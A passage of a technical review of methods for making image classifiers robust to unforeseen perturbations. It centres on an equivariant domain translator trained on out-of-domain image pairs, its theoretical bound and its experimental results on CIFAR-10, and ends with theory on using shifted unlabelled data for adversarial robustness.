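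The first term alone isn't enough, because many maps match the same two distributions. In the worked example, 10 + 2u and 12 − 2u both fit the target data perfectly, but 12 − 2u reverses the direction of every shift. In *Geometry-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for One-Sided Unsupervised Domain Mapping*, Fu, Gong and colleagues (2018) described this ambiguity for ordinary image translation and reduced it with a penalty much like the one above, using a known transformation, either a vertical flip or a quarter turn. When their network turned street photographs into maps that label each pixel, the quarter-turn penalty raised the share of correct pixels from 51.4% to 57.4%. Fu and colleagues used equivariance to preserve the content of the picture, whereas Zhu and colleagues want the equivariance itself and don't need to preserve the content.

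The choice of λ can change which translator training selects. In the worked example with λ = 1, the objective is 0.01 for the translator 10 + 2u, because it misses each shift by 0.1 and the penalty squares the error. For 10.5 + u, the objective is 0.5, all from the Wasserstein distance. Training would therefore select 10 + 2u, even though its bound is much worse, and λ would have to exceed 50 to reverse this. That threshold is specific to the example. On real images, the right λ depends on how sensitive the later classifier is to each kind of error, which the objective doesn't measure.

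If the critic's Lipschitz constant is at most some number k instead of 1, the best possible critic estimates k times W₁. Clipping sets k only indirectly, through the clipping range and the critic's design, so λ = 1 could mean quite different things for two different critics.

### Does the critic measure the Wasserstein distance?

Arjovsky and colleagues called weight clipping, which their own method uses, "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". A wide clipping range makes the critic slow to train, and a narrow one can make its training signal vanish. They kept clipping because it was simple and already worked well.

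Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, went further and argued that the training loss is not a meaningful approximation of the distance. Training a network cannot search over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and it uses only samples from the two distributions. Estimating the distance accurately would take impractically large batches of images.

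They also found that a better estimate for each batch makes worse pictures. A perfect generator, one that outputs actual images from the dataset, had a higher average batch distance than one that outputs only the centres of image clusters, which look like blurry averages. This is because a new batch of real images rarely contains a close match for each image in another batch, whereas a blurred average is moderately close to many. Stanczuk and colleagues attribute part of the problem to measuring distance pixel by pixel, and credit the success of these networks to the limit on the critic, not to the distance. Most of their analysis concerns a later version that replaces clipping with a penalty on the critic's slope, but the problem of estimating W₁ from samples applies to both.

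A translator trained this way can therefore produce convincing images without making I₃ small. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that W₁ is difficult to estimate and check their translators with the Fréchet inception distance (FID) instead. To compute it, one feeds both sets of images to Inception, an image classifier, and records the features that it produces. With μ₁ and μ₂ for the average features of the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ for their covariance matrices,

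FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance (like W₁, but averaging squared distances) between two bell-shaped distributions with these averages and covariances. Lower values mean more similar sets.

FID is a sensible measure of how similar images are to the target data in a neural network's feature space, which is arguably more relevant to classification than pixel distance. However, it does not bound W₁. Two sets of images can have the same feature means and covariances and still differ in other ways, so even an FID of zero would not show that I₃ is zero.

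### Equivariance with and without a formula

The equivariance penalty requires the image τ_t(φ(u)), which the designer can make only with a formula for the perturbation. Zhu and colleagues offer three versions of the penalty, depending on how much the designer knows about the perturbation.

If the formula is known, training draws one random setting for each source image, applies the two operations in both orders, and compares the results. A designer who knows the formula could also perturb the target images. The translator may still be useful because it provides more images for consistency training.

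A simulation may record the settings of a transformation even when its formula is unavailable. For example, a rendering program can store the camera angles for two pictures of a car even though no simple function turns one picture into the other. Another network then predicts the setting from the translated images, and the translator learns to make this prediction possible. *Learning Generalized Transformation Equivariant Representations via Autoencoding Transformations* (2019) justifies this approach for image features on the grounds that if the features are equivariant, one should be able to decode the transformation from the features of the original and the transformed image.

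The reverse doesn't hold, though. In the worked example, the translator 10 + 2u doubles every shift, yet a predictor could recover each shift without error by halving the distance between the two translated points. If the settings can be predicted, the translator has kept the information about the perturbation, but it may have changed the perturbation's size or form. Zhu and colleagues proposed this version without testing it, and left learning from simulated data to future work.

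Video usually comes with neither a formula nor settings. For this case Zhu and colleagues use two small networks, a projector and a predictor. The projector g takes a pair of images and returns a list of numbers describing the change between them. It does this for the source pair and for the translated pair:

z₁ = g( u, τ_t(u) )

z₂ = g( φ(u), φ(τ_t(u)) )

If the translator has preserved the perturbation, both pairs show the same change and z₁ should match z₂. For example, one could replace the projector with an optical-flow program, which estimates how far each part of a picture has moved between two frames. The penalty would then discourage the translator from changing the motion. Zhu and colleagues recommend this when the designer knows that the perturbation is a motion. Otherwise, the projector is trained alongside the translator and learns what to extract.

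A trainable projector can output the same vector for every pair. Then z₁ and z₂ would always match, and the penalty would give the translator no training signal. The predictor is meant to prevent this collapse. It predicts one of the two vectors from the other, and the loss is the cosine similarity between the prediction and the actual vector. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

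This arrangement comes from SimSiam, which Chen and He (2020) introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*. SimSiam learns image features without labels by matching two altered versions of the same photograph. It combines a predictor with a stop-gradient, which holds one side of the comparison fixed during each update. A simple classifier trained on the features reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet, but only 0.1%, no better than chance, when Chen and He removed either the predictor or the stop-gradient. Zhu and colleagues describe the predictor as the safeguard against collapse, but at least in SimSiam, the predictor did not prevent collapse without the stop-gradient.

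Even without collapse, this penalty is weaker than true equivariance. Suppose the projector returns the difference between its two inputs. The translator 10 + 2u doubles this difference, but the cosine similarity stays the same because the direction hasn't changed. A predictor could learn to correct for other regular distortions. The penalty therefore favours translators that preserve information about the perturbation, but it doesn't guarantee the correct amount of perturbation. In practice, it did much better than this might suggest. When Zhu and colleagues measured equivariance directly, it came fairly close to the version with a known formula.

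Later work on learning image features rather than translators also does without recorded settings. *Equivariant Representation Learning for Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Learning via Image Reconstruction* (2024) learns equivariant features by training a network to reconstruct images. In one test, the transformations were known for only 20% of the training data. The method used all the data and significantly outperformed SIE, an earlier method that could use only that 20%. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) also needs no recorded settings. Pairs without settings are much easier to collect, so a method that learns less from each pair may still learn more overall.

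### Building rotation into the translator

For some perturbations, the designer can skip the penalty and use a network that is equivariant by construction. An ordinary convolutional layer is already equivariant to sideways shifts because it applies the same small filter across the whole image. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend this to rotation in *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors*. Their layers apply each filter in several rotated copies and store each copy's responses separately. When the input turns by one of these angles, the responses turn with it and move to the correspondingly rotated copy. The equivariance is exact for a continuous image, but a pixel grid introduces an error that shrinks with the square of the pixel spacing.

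Photographs rarely have exact rotational symmetry, because a camera at an angle turns a round cup rim into an ellipse. Tan and colleagues therefore add a version in which the network learns a stretch of the plane. The network undoes the stretch, rotates, and reapplies the stretch. The error bound gains a term proportional to the gap between the learned stretch and the one that fits the dataset. Training is not guaranteed to find the right stretch, but the learned version outperformed strict rotation in all the unpaired translation tests.

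The experiments used quarter turns. Converting daytime street scenes to night with CycleGAN gave an FID of 43.5 with ordinary layers, 38.7 with rotation-equivariant ones and 36.9 with the learned stretch. Most other gains were smaller, and strict rotation equivariance raised the FID from 41.8 to 42.7 when CycleGAN was used to make old faces young. Equivariance thus did not have to make images less realistic, even though the equivariant CycleGAN had only a quarter as many parameters (2.8 million instead of 11.4 million).

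A translator of this kind would make I₂ nearly zero for the rotations in its design, with no λ to choose, but those rotations are a much narrower set of changes than Zhu and colleagues need to handle. Their rotation tests used arbitrary angles of up to 30 degrees in either direction, which would require more finely spaced copies of each filter. For a new viewpoint, nobody knows how to turn a filter to match the side of a chair that the camera can't see. Such layers are an option when the designer has a formula for the change, but the projector and predictor need only pairs.

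### Step two: training the classifier

With the trained translator φ* frozen, the classifier minimises

L_classifier(f) + λ₁ I₁(f, φ*) + λ₂ I₁(f, id)

L_classifier is the usual penalty for wrong labels on the target data. The middle term penalises inconsistent answers on translated source pairs. The last term uses id, the translator that changes nothing, so it penalises inconsistent answers on the unaltered source pairs. Zhu and colleagues normally set both weights to 0.5, but used λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0 for viewpoint changes learned from video.

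They kept the last term because it often gave the best results. The theorem allows this, since it holds for any φ, including id, and the average of two upper bounds is also an upper bound. But the theorem gives no reason to expect an improvement. Source images that look nothing like the target data have a large I₃, and averaging that bound with a better one usually gives a worse bound than the better one alone. The benefit must come from something outside the theory, such as the greater variety of pairs, or perturbations that the translator failed to preserve.

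Setting λ₁ to zero removes the translator and leaves unsupervised data augmentation (UDA), the method of Xie and colleagues. Their full objective is

min over θ of E[ −log p_θ(y | x) ] + λ E[ CE( p_θ̃(· | x′), p_θ(· | x̂′) ) ]

Here x is a labelled image, x′ an unlabelled image and x̂′ its perturbed version. The network with parameters θ assigns probabilities p_θ to the classes. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for predicting the wrong label, but with the network's own prediction in place of the label. The parameters θ̃ are a copy of θ held fixed during the update. Xie and colleagues mostly set λ to 1. When Zhu and colleagues apply UDA to source data, x′ and x̂′ are the two members of a source pair.

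The original method includes three further techniques that assume the unlabelled images belong to the target classes. It skips images for which no class has a probability above a threshold (0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ImageNet). It sharpens the network's predictions, so that a class with a moderate lead gets most of the probability. When the unlabelled images come from elsewhere, it first keeps only those that a classifier most confidently assigns to each target class. Applied to house numbers, this filter would keep the images that the classifier most confidently labels as trucks or frogs, but that confidence is a poor indicator of whether an image is useful for learning rotation.

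The theory behind UDA doesn't extend to such data either. In Xie and colleagues' account, a label spreads between images that the perturbation links together. They derive the probability that the method cannot infer the label of a new image:

Σ P_i (1 − P_i)^m

P_i is the probability that a labelled image falls in linked group i, and m is the number of labelled images. No rotation or colour change links a house number to a labelled photograph of a frog, so the groups of house numbers have P_i = 0 and add nothing to the sum. If consistency on house numbers helps with frogs, it does so because the same network weights process both, an effect this theory does not include. The bound of Zhu and colleagues covers this case, but nearly all of its uncertainty is in I₃.

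The translator moderately increases training time. Training it took 75 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 79 for the perturbation generator of Robey and colleagues. Training the classifier then took 97 seconds per pass with both consistency terms and 83 with the translated pairs alone, compared with 78 for UDA. Translating all the source images in advance could shorten classifier training. Each new source dataset also needs its own translator, which is a larger burden than the added time per pass.

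### Where the classifier's training departs from the bound

The proof requires a loss ℓ that obeys the triangle inequality, but the classifier trains with the KL divergence, which does not. For example, three predictions in a two-class problem might give the first class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The KL divergence from the first prediction to the third is 1.76, but the divergences from the first to the second and from the second to the third add up to only 0.88, so such a sum can't serve as an upper bound.

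The gap does little harm, because the KL divergence bounds the total variation distance, which does obey the triangle inequality. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality states that it is at most √(KL/2). If the average KL divergence on translated pairs is 0.02, their average total variation distance is at most 0.1, and the theorem applies with total variation as ℓ. Training with the KL divergence therefore pushes down a valid version of I₁, though it doesn't help with the other two terms.

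A more serious problem is that the Lipschitz constant K may be infinite, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. It usually is when the robustness loss is the share of perturbed versions whose label changes. Suppose an image lies just on the "cat" side of the decision boundary and a tenth of its perturbed versions fall on the "dog" side, so its robustness loss is 0.1. A tiny change to the image can move it across the boundary. Its own label is then "dog", but about nine tenths of the perturbed versions are still on the "cat" side, so the loss jumps to about 0.9. No finite K can limit this jump, so the bound is infinite unless the translated images match the target data exactly.

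Smoother losses avoid the jump, but the training objective still doesn't keep K small. In the worked example, K can grow even with the equivariant translator 10.5 + u. If the model is constant between 10.4 and 11.6 and rises as before on either side, its outputs are perfectly consistent on both translated pairs, so I₁ and I₂ are both zero. The target points 10 and 12 lie outside the flat stretch, so the true robustness loss is still 1.1. K grows to 5.9, making the bound 2.95. Real datasets contain thousands of images and leave fewer gaps of this kind, but the guarantee depends on K, which nobody has computed for these classifiers.

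I₂ has a similar weakness. The translator's penalty compares pixels, while I₂ compares the classifier's outputs. Small pixel errors have little effect on a smooth classifier's outputs but may change a sensitive classifier's outputs a lot. The attacks of Mądry and colleagues exploit this sensitivity.

I₂ is hard to define for viewpoint changes. The image τ_t(φ(u)) should show the translated object from another side, but a translated frame may not depict any real object with a hidden side to show. Zhu and colleagues make the formula legitimate by allowing τ to be random, so that τ samples one of many possible hidden sides. There is still no correct image to check the translator against. For video, the visible evidence is that the translated frames appear to move in the same way as the originals.

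The bound is best read as an argument for making the translator both accurate and equivariant, and then training the classifier on translated pairs. It gives no numerical guarantee for any classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained.

### Whether a good translator exists

The theorem holds for every translator, but the method needs one that is both equivariant and accurate, and for some pairs of datasets there may be none. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that no suitable translator exists if the source data, even with all their perturbed versions included, have a lower intrinsic dimension than the target data. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which a dataset's images can vary. Handwritten digits vary in slant, thickness and shape, while photographs also vary in lighting, colour, background and more. A translator from digits to photographs that has no random input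 must produce all that variety from the digits.

The definition of equivariance directly rules out some cases. Consider a perturbation that makes colours stronger or weaker. It leaves a greyscale digit u unchanged, so τ_t(u) = u. If φ is equivariant, then

τ_t(φ(u)) = φ(τ_t(u)) = φ(u)

and the translated image must also be unaffected by the colour change, which means that it is grey. No translator can turn greyscale digits into colourful photographs and be exactly equivariant to this perturbation. The same argument applies whenever a perturbation leaves source images as they are but alters target images. It fits the observation by Zhu and colleagues that colour changes were especially difficult to preserve when the source was MNIST.

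The conflict between equivariance and matching the target data is partial for some pairs of datasets. When Zhu and colleagues translated house numbers to resemble CIFAR-10, improving equivariance made the translated images match the target data less well. The conflict was weaker when they swapped source and target, which is consistent with the conjecture if photographs vary in more ways than house numbers. A designer can detect this conflict without any perturbed target images, because training the translator to be equivariant then worsens its FID. Zhu and colleagues use that FID to choose between source datasets.

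## What the experiments with the translator found

It is hard to test robustness to a perturbation that nobody can write as code, because there are no perturbed target images to test a model on. In most of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues therefore used perturbations with a formula, which they applied to target images only in the final test. One experiment used real viewpoint changes filmed on video, and its results are harder to interpret.

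### Datasets and measurements

The main target dataset was CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as a second target. The source datasets ranged from similar to the target to very different from it. STL-10 is the closest to CIFAR-10, because it contains small photographs in ten classes, nine of which are also in CIFAR-10. The others included SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs), CelebA (celebrities' faces), Caltech-256 (objects in 256 categories), MNIST, and CIFAR-100.

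Most tests used RandAugment, which here applied two operations chosen at random from a list of 14. Some shear, shift or rotate the image, others change its brightness, colour, contrast or sharpness, and one leaves it unchanged. A second set of tests used rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. In both cases, code perturbed the source images to make transformed pairs, but training included no perturbed CIFAR-10 images.

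This imitates level 3, where transformed pairs exist only in other data, but simplifies it by using the same code to perturb the source and test images. The pairs therefore showed exactly the perturbation in the test images. A designer who collects real-world examples can't count on such a close match.

The classifier was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Zhu and colleagues left out the usual augmentation, such as flips and crops, to keep its effects separate from those of the perturbation under study. Without it, standard training reached only 89.0% accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, while networks of this kind usually reach about 95% with flips and crops.

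The tests used 20 randomly perturbed versions of each image to compute two measures. The first, robust classification accuracy, is the share of perturbed images that the classifier labels correctly. The second is the share that it gives the same label as the original image, whether or not that label is correct. This second measure equals 1 minus the robustness loss when ℓ counts changed labels.

### Translated house numbers

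The Fréchet inception distance (FID) between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is 130.7. Translation reduced it to below 30, with or without an equivariance penalty in the translator's training. Matching the look of the target data therefore didn't depend on preserving the perturbation.

The penalty made the translator much more equivariant. The mean squared difference between the results of translating first and perturbing first was 3.3 without a penalty, 0.8 with the projector and predictor, and 0.4 with the penalty that uses the formula. The projector and predictor removed most of the error without using the formula or the settings. In the example pictures, the translator turns rotated house numbers into rotated CIFAR-like images with either penalty.

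Zhu and colleagues also trained a translator on a real perturbation, using 1,015 images from a collection of scenes under different lights as source data and 5,000 STL-10 photographs as target data. The changes in lighting seem to survive translation, but the only evidence is a few pictures, and the paper reports no classifier results for this experiment.

### Accuracy on perturbed images

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with RandAugment. UDA (unsupervised data augmentation) here means consistency training on the source pairs without translation. The "oracle" applies consistency regularisation to perturbed CIFAR-10 images, which is impossible when the perturbation is unforeseen. The last column gives each method's improvement over standard training as a share of the oracle's 12.6-point improvement.

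| Training | Source data | Perturbed images correct | Label unchanged | Unperturbed images correct | Share of oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 79.1% | 82.5% | 89.0% | – |
| Generator | SVHN | 68.7% | 77.4% | 78.9% | below standard |
| UDA | SVHN | 82.3% | 85.5% | 88.2% | 25% |
| Translator | SVHN | 83.2% | 86.7% | 89.9% | 33% |
| Generator | STL-10 | 72.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% | below standard |
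| UDA | STL-10 | 85.8% | 89.5% | 89.9% | 53% |
| Translator | STL-10 | 87.8% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 69% |
| Oracle | – | 91.7% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 100% |

Most of the gain comes from the source pairs rather than from translating them. With either source, UDA achieved a little over three quarters of the translator's improvement (3.2 of 4.1 points with SVHN, and 6.7 of 8.7 with STL-10). Training on SVHN's pairs of house numbers makes a classifier of animals and vehicles more robust even when the pairs are not translated.

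The choice of source data also mattered more than translation. Untranslated STL-10 pairs gave 85.8%, which is 2.6 points more than translated SVHN pairs.

With SVHN, the translator's lead over UDA was only 0.9 points, and much of it may be due to a better classifier overall. The translator's classifier was 1.7 points more accurate than UDA's on unperturbed images but lost slightly more accuracy when they were perturbed (6.7 points against 5.9). However, it changed its label less often, so the benefit wasn't only in ordinary accuracy. The case for translation is clearer with STL-10, where the translator's classifier was more accurate on unperturbed images and also lost less under perturbation (3.2 points against 4.1).

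Untranslated pairs probably help less when the source data look less like the target data because learned consistency weakens on images unlike those it was learned from. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that vision models of many designs and sizes were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and that this gap grew on out-of-distribution images. That study did not train for consistency on one dataset and test on another, but a similar weakening would explain why UDA gained only half as much from SVHN as from STL-10.

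### What the equivariance penalty adds

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with different translators. Every version that used a translator was also trained on the untranslated pairs. The two consistency terms together had the same weight as UDA's single term, so a heavier penalty can't explain the differences.

| Source pairs | SVHN: perturbed | SVHN: unperturbed | STL-10: perturbed | STL-10: unperturbed |
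|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 79.1% | 89.0% | 79.1% | 89.0% |
| Untranslated (UDA) | 82.3% | 88.2% | 85.8% | 89.9% |
| Translated, no equivariance penalty | 82.8% | 88.5% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| Translated, projector and predictor | 83.2% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 91.0% |
| Translated, penalty with the formula | 83.7% | 89.5% | 88.1% | 91.2% |

With STL-10, a translator without the penalty improved on UDA by only 0.4 points on perturbed images, and adding the projector and predictor gained another 1.6. Making source images look like the target data therefore helped little unless the translator preserved the perturbation. This agrees with the theory, in which a translator that matches the target data but distorts the perturbation can give a poor bound.

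With SVHN, the two steps added 0.5 and 0.4 points, little more than the uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.3 points that Zhu and colleagues give for each score. They call the equivariant translator the key to learning unforeseen robustness. It was the key to the advantage over UDA with STL-10, but the pairs themselves contributed more to robustness.

Knowing the formula raised accuracy by only another 0.3 to 0.5 points. A designer who has pairs without a formula or settings therefore loses little accuracy at this stage, at least for changes like those in RandAugment. The projector and predictor also add little to the translator's training time, raising it from 64 to 75 seconds per pass through the data.

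### Robustness and ordinary accuracy

Too much weight on the consistency penalty can make a classifier less accurate. To measure this effect, Zhu and colleagues increased the weight from 0 to 5, with STL-10 as the source and rotation as the perturbation.

At first, a larger weight improved both the consistency of predictions and accuracy on unperturbed images. Beyond a certain point, consistency kept rising but accuracy on those images fell. UDA and the translator both followed this pattern, and the translator did better at every weight. Once accuracy began to fall, the translator also had a better trade-off between consistency and accuracy, so changing UDA's weight was not enough to match the translator's results.

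The first stage offers a practical way to set the weight. A designer can't measure accuracy on target images under an unforeseen perturbation, but can measure ordinary accuracy on a labelled validation set. If other perturbations behave like rotation, it should be fairly safe to raise the weight until ordinary accuracy stops improving.

### Why the perturbation generator fell below standard training

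Zhu and colleagues trained MUNIT, the image-translation network that Robey and colleagues had used, on source pairs. They then used it to alter CIFAR-10 images and trained the classifier to give consistent answers on the original and altered images. On perturbed test images, the classifier scored 10.4 points below standard training when the source was SVHN and 7.0 points below when it was STL-10. Robey and colleagues, however, had reported gains when they reused a generator on another dataset.

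Almost all of the loss was already present on unperturbed images, where accuracy fell by 10.1 and 6.1 points. The perturbation lowered these classifiers' accuracy by a further 10.2 and 10.8 points, about the same as the 9.9-point drop with standard training. The generated images therefore provided no protection and made the classifiers less accurate on unperturbed images.

Zhu and colleagues suggest two causes. One is the difference between the datasets. The generator learns from source images but has to alter target images, which it has never seen. The translator processes only images from the source it trained on, and the classifier then learns from its output.

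The other is the complexity of RandAugment. Robey and colleagues had transferred single changes, such as a new background colour, darker pictures or snow, between what they called "similar yet unseen datasets". On small images, their generators needed only two numbers to describe such a change. RandAugment combines two of 14 operations. Most of these have their own strength, and some move pixels around. Zhou and colleagues knew of no MUNIT-like network that had learned even rotation.

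Complexity seems to have been a large part of the problem, since the generator failed even with STL-10, which contains similar photographs to CIFAR-10 and mostly the same classes. The difference between datasets probably made things worse, since the loss was larger with SVHN. In one of Robey and colleagues' own tests, a generator trained to remove colour from SVHN gained only 1 to 3 points on digits with photographic backgrounds.

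Poor generated images can make a model worse when it is trained with a consistency penalty. Suppose the generator turns a truck and a ship into similar brown smears. The penalty trains the model to give the same prediction for each image and its smear. Because the two smears are similar, this pushes the predictions for trucks and ships towards each other.

This comparison doesn't show how well generators work in general. Robey and colleagues trained their classifiers on generated images with the correct labels, often using the most damaging of several draws, while Zhu and colleagues added a consistency penalty. The comparison also left out Wong and Kolter's conditional variational autoencoder, which learns from transformed pairs and included special modules for learning rotation. It would have been a stronger competitor because the source data provide such pairs.

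### Viewpoint changes from video

The source data for the real-world test came from Objectron, a collection of short videos that each show an object from changing viewpoints. Zhu and colleagues took random frames from each video and paired each one with others up to 10 frames away. Ten frames last about a third of a second at an ordinary video rate, so most pairs probably show only a small change of viewpoint. The translator made the frames resemble CIFAR-10 images, and the classifier trained on only the translated pairs.

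CIFAR-10 has no second view of its objects, so the test used ordinary geometric changes instead. The paper's text mentions six of these changes, but its results cover seven.

| Substitute change | Standard training | UDA | Translator | Translator's gain over standard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine (rotation, shift, scaling and shear) | 69.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% | 1.7 |
| Rotation | 83.3% | 83.4% | 84.5% | 1.2 |
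| Perspective | 61.6% | 54.8% | 63.2% | 1.6 |
| Crop | 85.5% | 85.4% | 86.2% | 0.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 85.9% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 1.4 |
| Fisheye | 43.7% | 33.9% | 43.8% | 0.1 |
| Thin plate spline (smooth warping) | 81.6% | 81.4% | 82.8% | 1.2 |

The translator's classifier scored highest on every change, but its average gain over standard training was only 1.1 points. The 0.1-point gain on fisheye images is not evidence of an improvement, since the uncertainty on the standard result alone was 1.2 points.

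Translation mattered much more here than with RandAugment. Untranslated video pairs lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points compared with standard training, mainly because of large losses on perspective and fisheye changes. The reason for these losses is unclear, but they show that consistency training on source data can be worse than no consistency training.

The test provides little evidence about robustness to viewpoint, because all seven substitutes warp or crop a flat picture and none shows a side of the object that isn't visible in the original photograph. The gains may not be due to robustness either. A classifier that is generally about a point more accurate could produce most of them, and Zhu and colleagues don't report accuracy on unperturbed images for this experiment. A direct test would need a target dataset with several views of each object and would use only one of those views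 in training.

### Choosing source data

The choice of source data made a large difference to robustness, but a designer without perturbed target images can't test which source works best. Zhu and colleagues propose training an equivariant translator for each candidate source and choosing the one whose translated images have the lowest FID to the target data. A high FID suggests that the translator couldn't match the target data while also preserving the perturbation.

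They compared this score with the robust classification accuracy that each source produced. The correlation was −0.91 for classifiers trained with the translator and −0.94 for UDA, where −1 would mean that accuracy falls in a straight line as FID rises. The FID after translation without an equivariance penalty and the FID between the original datasets both predicted accuracy less well. Only the equivariant translator's FID correctly ranked CelebA (faces) above SVHN (house numbers) as a source for learning RandAugment on CIFAR-10.

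Direct FID has two weaknesses as a guide to choosing a source dataset. It doesn't depend on the perturbation, so it ranks sources in the same order for rotation as for colour changes. It also stays the same when source and target are swapped, although robustness transferred better from CIFAR-10 to SVHN than from SVHN to CIFAR-10. The translator's FID can reflect both the perturbation and the direction of transfer.

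The evidence for this method is promising but limited. Zhu and colleagues list only six sources for CIFAR-10, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.91 runs from about −0.38 to −0.99, and the true relationship could be much weaker.

The score also doesn't measure whether the pairs show the right perturbation. This wasn't an issue in the experiments, because the same code perturbed every source. But if the source were a video collection in which the camera hardly moves, a translator could easily preserve the tiny changes while matching the target data. The source would get an excellent score, yet a classifier would learn almost nothing from it about viewpoint. Someone still has to inspect the source data to judge whether they contain the relevant change.

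### Adding source pairs to ordinary augmentation

The translator can also provide extra training data when the perturbation is known. Zhu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with RandAugment applied to the CIFAR-10 images, then added consistency training on STL-10 pairs. This is close to the original purpose of UDA, which is to improve a classifier with additional unlabelled images.

The translated pairs improved both robustness and ordinary accuracy about twice as much as UDA did. They also raised accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.2 points on CIFAR-10.2, two newer sets of photographs in the same ten classes, and by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10-C. UDA barely helped on any of these three sets.

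The CIFAR-10-C experiment comes closest to testing perturbations that appear in neither the source nor the target data. The test is only partial, because the corruptions include changes in brightness and contrast, which RandAugment also makes. The gain of 2.4 points over 15 corruptions could come from the corruptions that resemble RandAugment's operations, from better recognition in general, or from some robustness to noise and weather.

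### Untested conditions and later work

All the reported classifiers used the same network design and worked on images 32 pixels wide, the size used in CIFAR-10. Larger photographs contain more detail for a translator to reproduce and give it more ways to distort a perturbation. The gains might also shrink for a classifier that already uses strong augmentation, although the experiment with STL-10 and RandAugment suggests they wouldn't vanish. None of the main tests covers level 4, where no examples of the perturbation exist anywhere, because the method needs source pairs.

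As of December 2026, searches by title and topic had found no independent replication, direct extension or public code, though a citation search might find some. Replication would be especially useful for the comparison with generators, because Robey still recommended the generator approach in a later thesis, including for "a new and possibly different data set".

Zhu and colleagues hoped someone would build a general image-translation model that designers could adapt to each new source, instead of training a translator from scratch. They also encouraged dataset makers to include validation images with many kinds of variation. These images would help with training and testing, and would make substitutes like the fisheye test unnecessary.

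Newer generative models offer another way to handle viewpoint. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) leaves the classifier unchanged and alters the photograph before classification. Its method, FOCAL, uses a model called TRELLIS to generate views of the object from other directions based on a single photograph. FOCAL scores these views and passes the best one to the classifier. Canonicalisation normally fails when part of the object is hidden in the photograph, but TRELLIS can fill in a plausible hidden side from what it has learned about other objects.

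This work tested viewpoint directly, with collections of 46,000 three-dimensional models and 19,000 real videos filmed around objects. It used only the videos in which some views were clearly better than others. FOCAL improved accuracy on these videos, but the test included only frames for which the classifier had given the correct label a probability below 0.3 or below 0.5. Almost any other view might have done better than these difficult frames, so selecting them may account for part of the improvement.

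A model like TRELLIS could also generate training pairs directly from the target photographs. This would give the designer a rough substitute for the missing formula, with no need for source videos or a translator. But the generated hidden sides of objects would have to be realistic, and a photograph 32 pixels wide may not contain enough detail for that.

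## Out-of-domain images and robust teacher models

A domain translator needs source data that show the perturbation, but out-of-domain data can help even without showing it. A designer can add out-of-domain images to adversarial training, or transfer robustness from a teacher network that has already become robust on other data.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, compare the amount of data that ordinary and robust learning need. In the simplest version of their model, there are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each example is a list of d numbers:

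x = yμ + noise

μ is the average example of class 1, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight and outputs the sign of the sum. The attacker may shift each number by up to ε.

If d is large and σ grows no faster than d^¼, two labelled examples are enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. Each number gives only weak evidence about the class, but the combined evidence from thousands of numbers is reliable. An attacker can shift every number slightly in the harmful direction, and the effects of these shifts also add up.

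Robust learning therefore needs more data. Deng and colleagues prove that every learning algorithm has an expected error close to 50% under attack if the number of labelled examples is below the order of

ε²√d / log d

This lower bound gives a rate of growth, not an exact number. Going from 100 numbers per example to 10,000 multiplies it by five.

### Unlabelled images from a shifted domain

Unlabelled data can fill this gap. The method trains a first classifier on a few labelled target examples, uses it to label the out-of-domain data, and trains the final classifier on the result. These automatic labels, called pseudo-labels, are useful only if the two domains are similar enough. Deng and colleagues measure the difference as

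d_ν = max( ‖μ̃₁ − μ₁‖, ‖μ̃₂ − μ₂‖ ) / ‖μ̃₁ − μ̃₂‖

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class averages in the target data, and μ̃₁ and μ̃₂ are those in the shifted data. If d_ν is below a constant no larger than ¼, a fixed number of labelled examples and about ε²√d log d unlabelled ones bring the error under attack down to 1%. Apart from logarithmic factors, this upper bound matches the lower one, so cheap unlabelled data can replace almost all of the labelled data.

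When d_ν is ½ or more, some shifted domains raise the error to 49% or higher. For example, suppose the target classes are centred at −1 and 1 on a line and the shifted classes at −1 and 5. The final classifier puts its boundary halfway between the shifted classes, at 2. Both target classes then fall on the same side, so half of the target examples get the wrong label.

Shifted data can even work better than unlabelled data from the target domain. Suppose each example has two features, with class averages (2, 1) and (−2, −1), σ = 0.5 and ε = 1. The attacker can completely cancel the average difference in the second feature, so a robust classifier should ignore it. With plenty of target data, the method would learn the weights (2, 1), which still use the second feature and give an error of 3.7% under attack. With shifted data whose averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), it would learn the weights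 (1, 0), which give an error of 2.3% under attack. The attack moves the target averages to these shifted averages, so ordinary learning on the shifted data finds the robust classifier.

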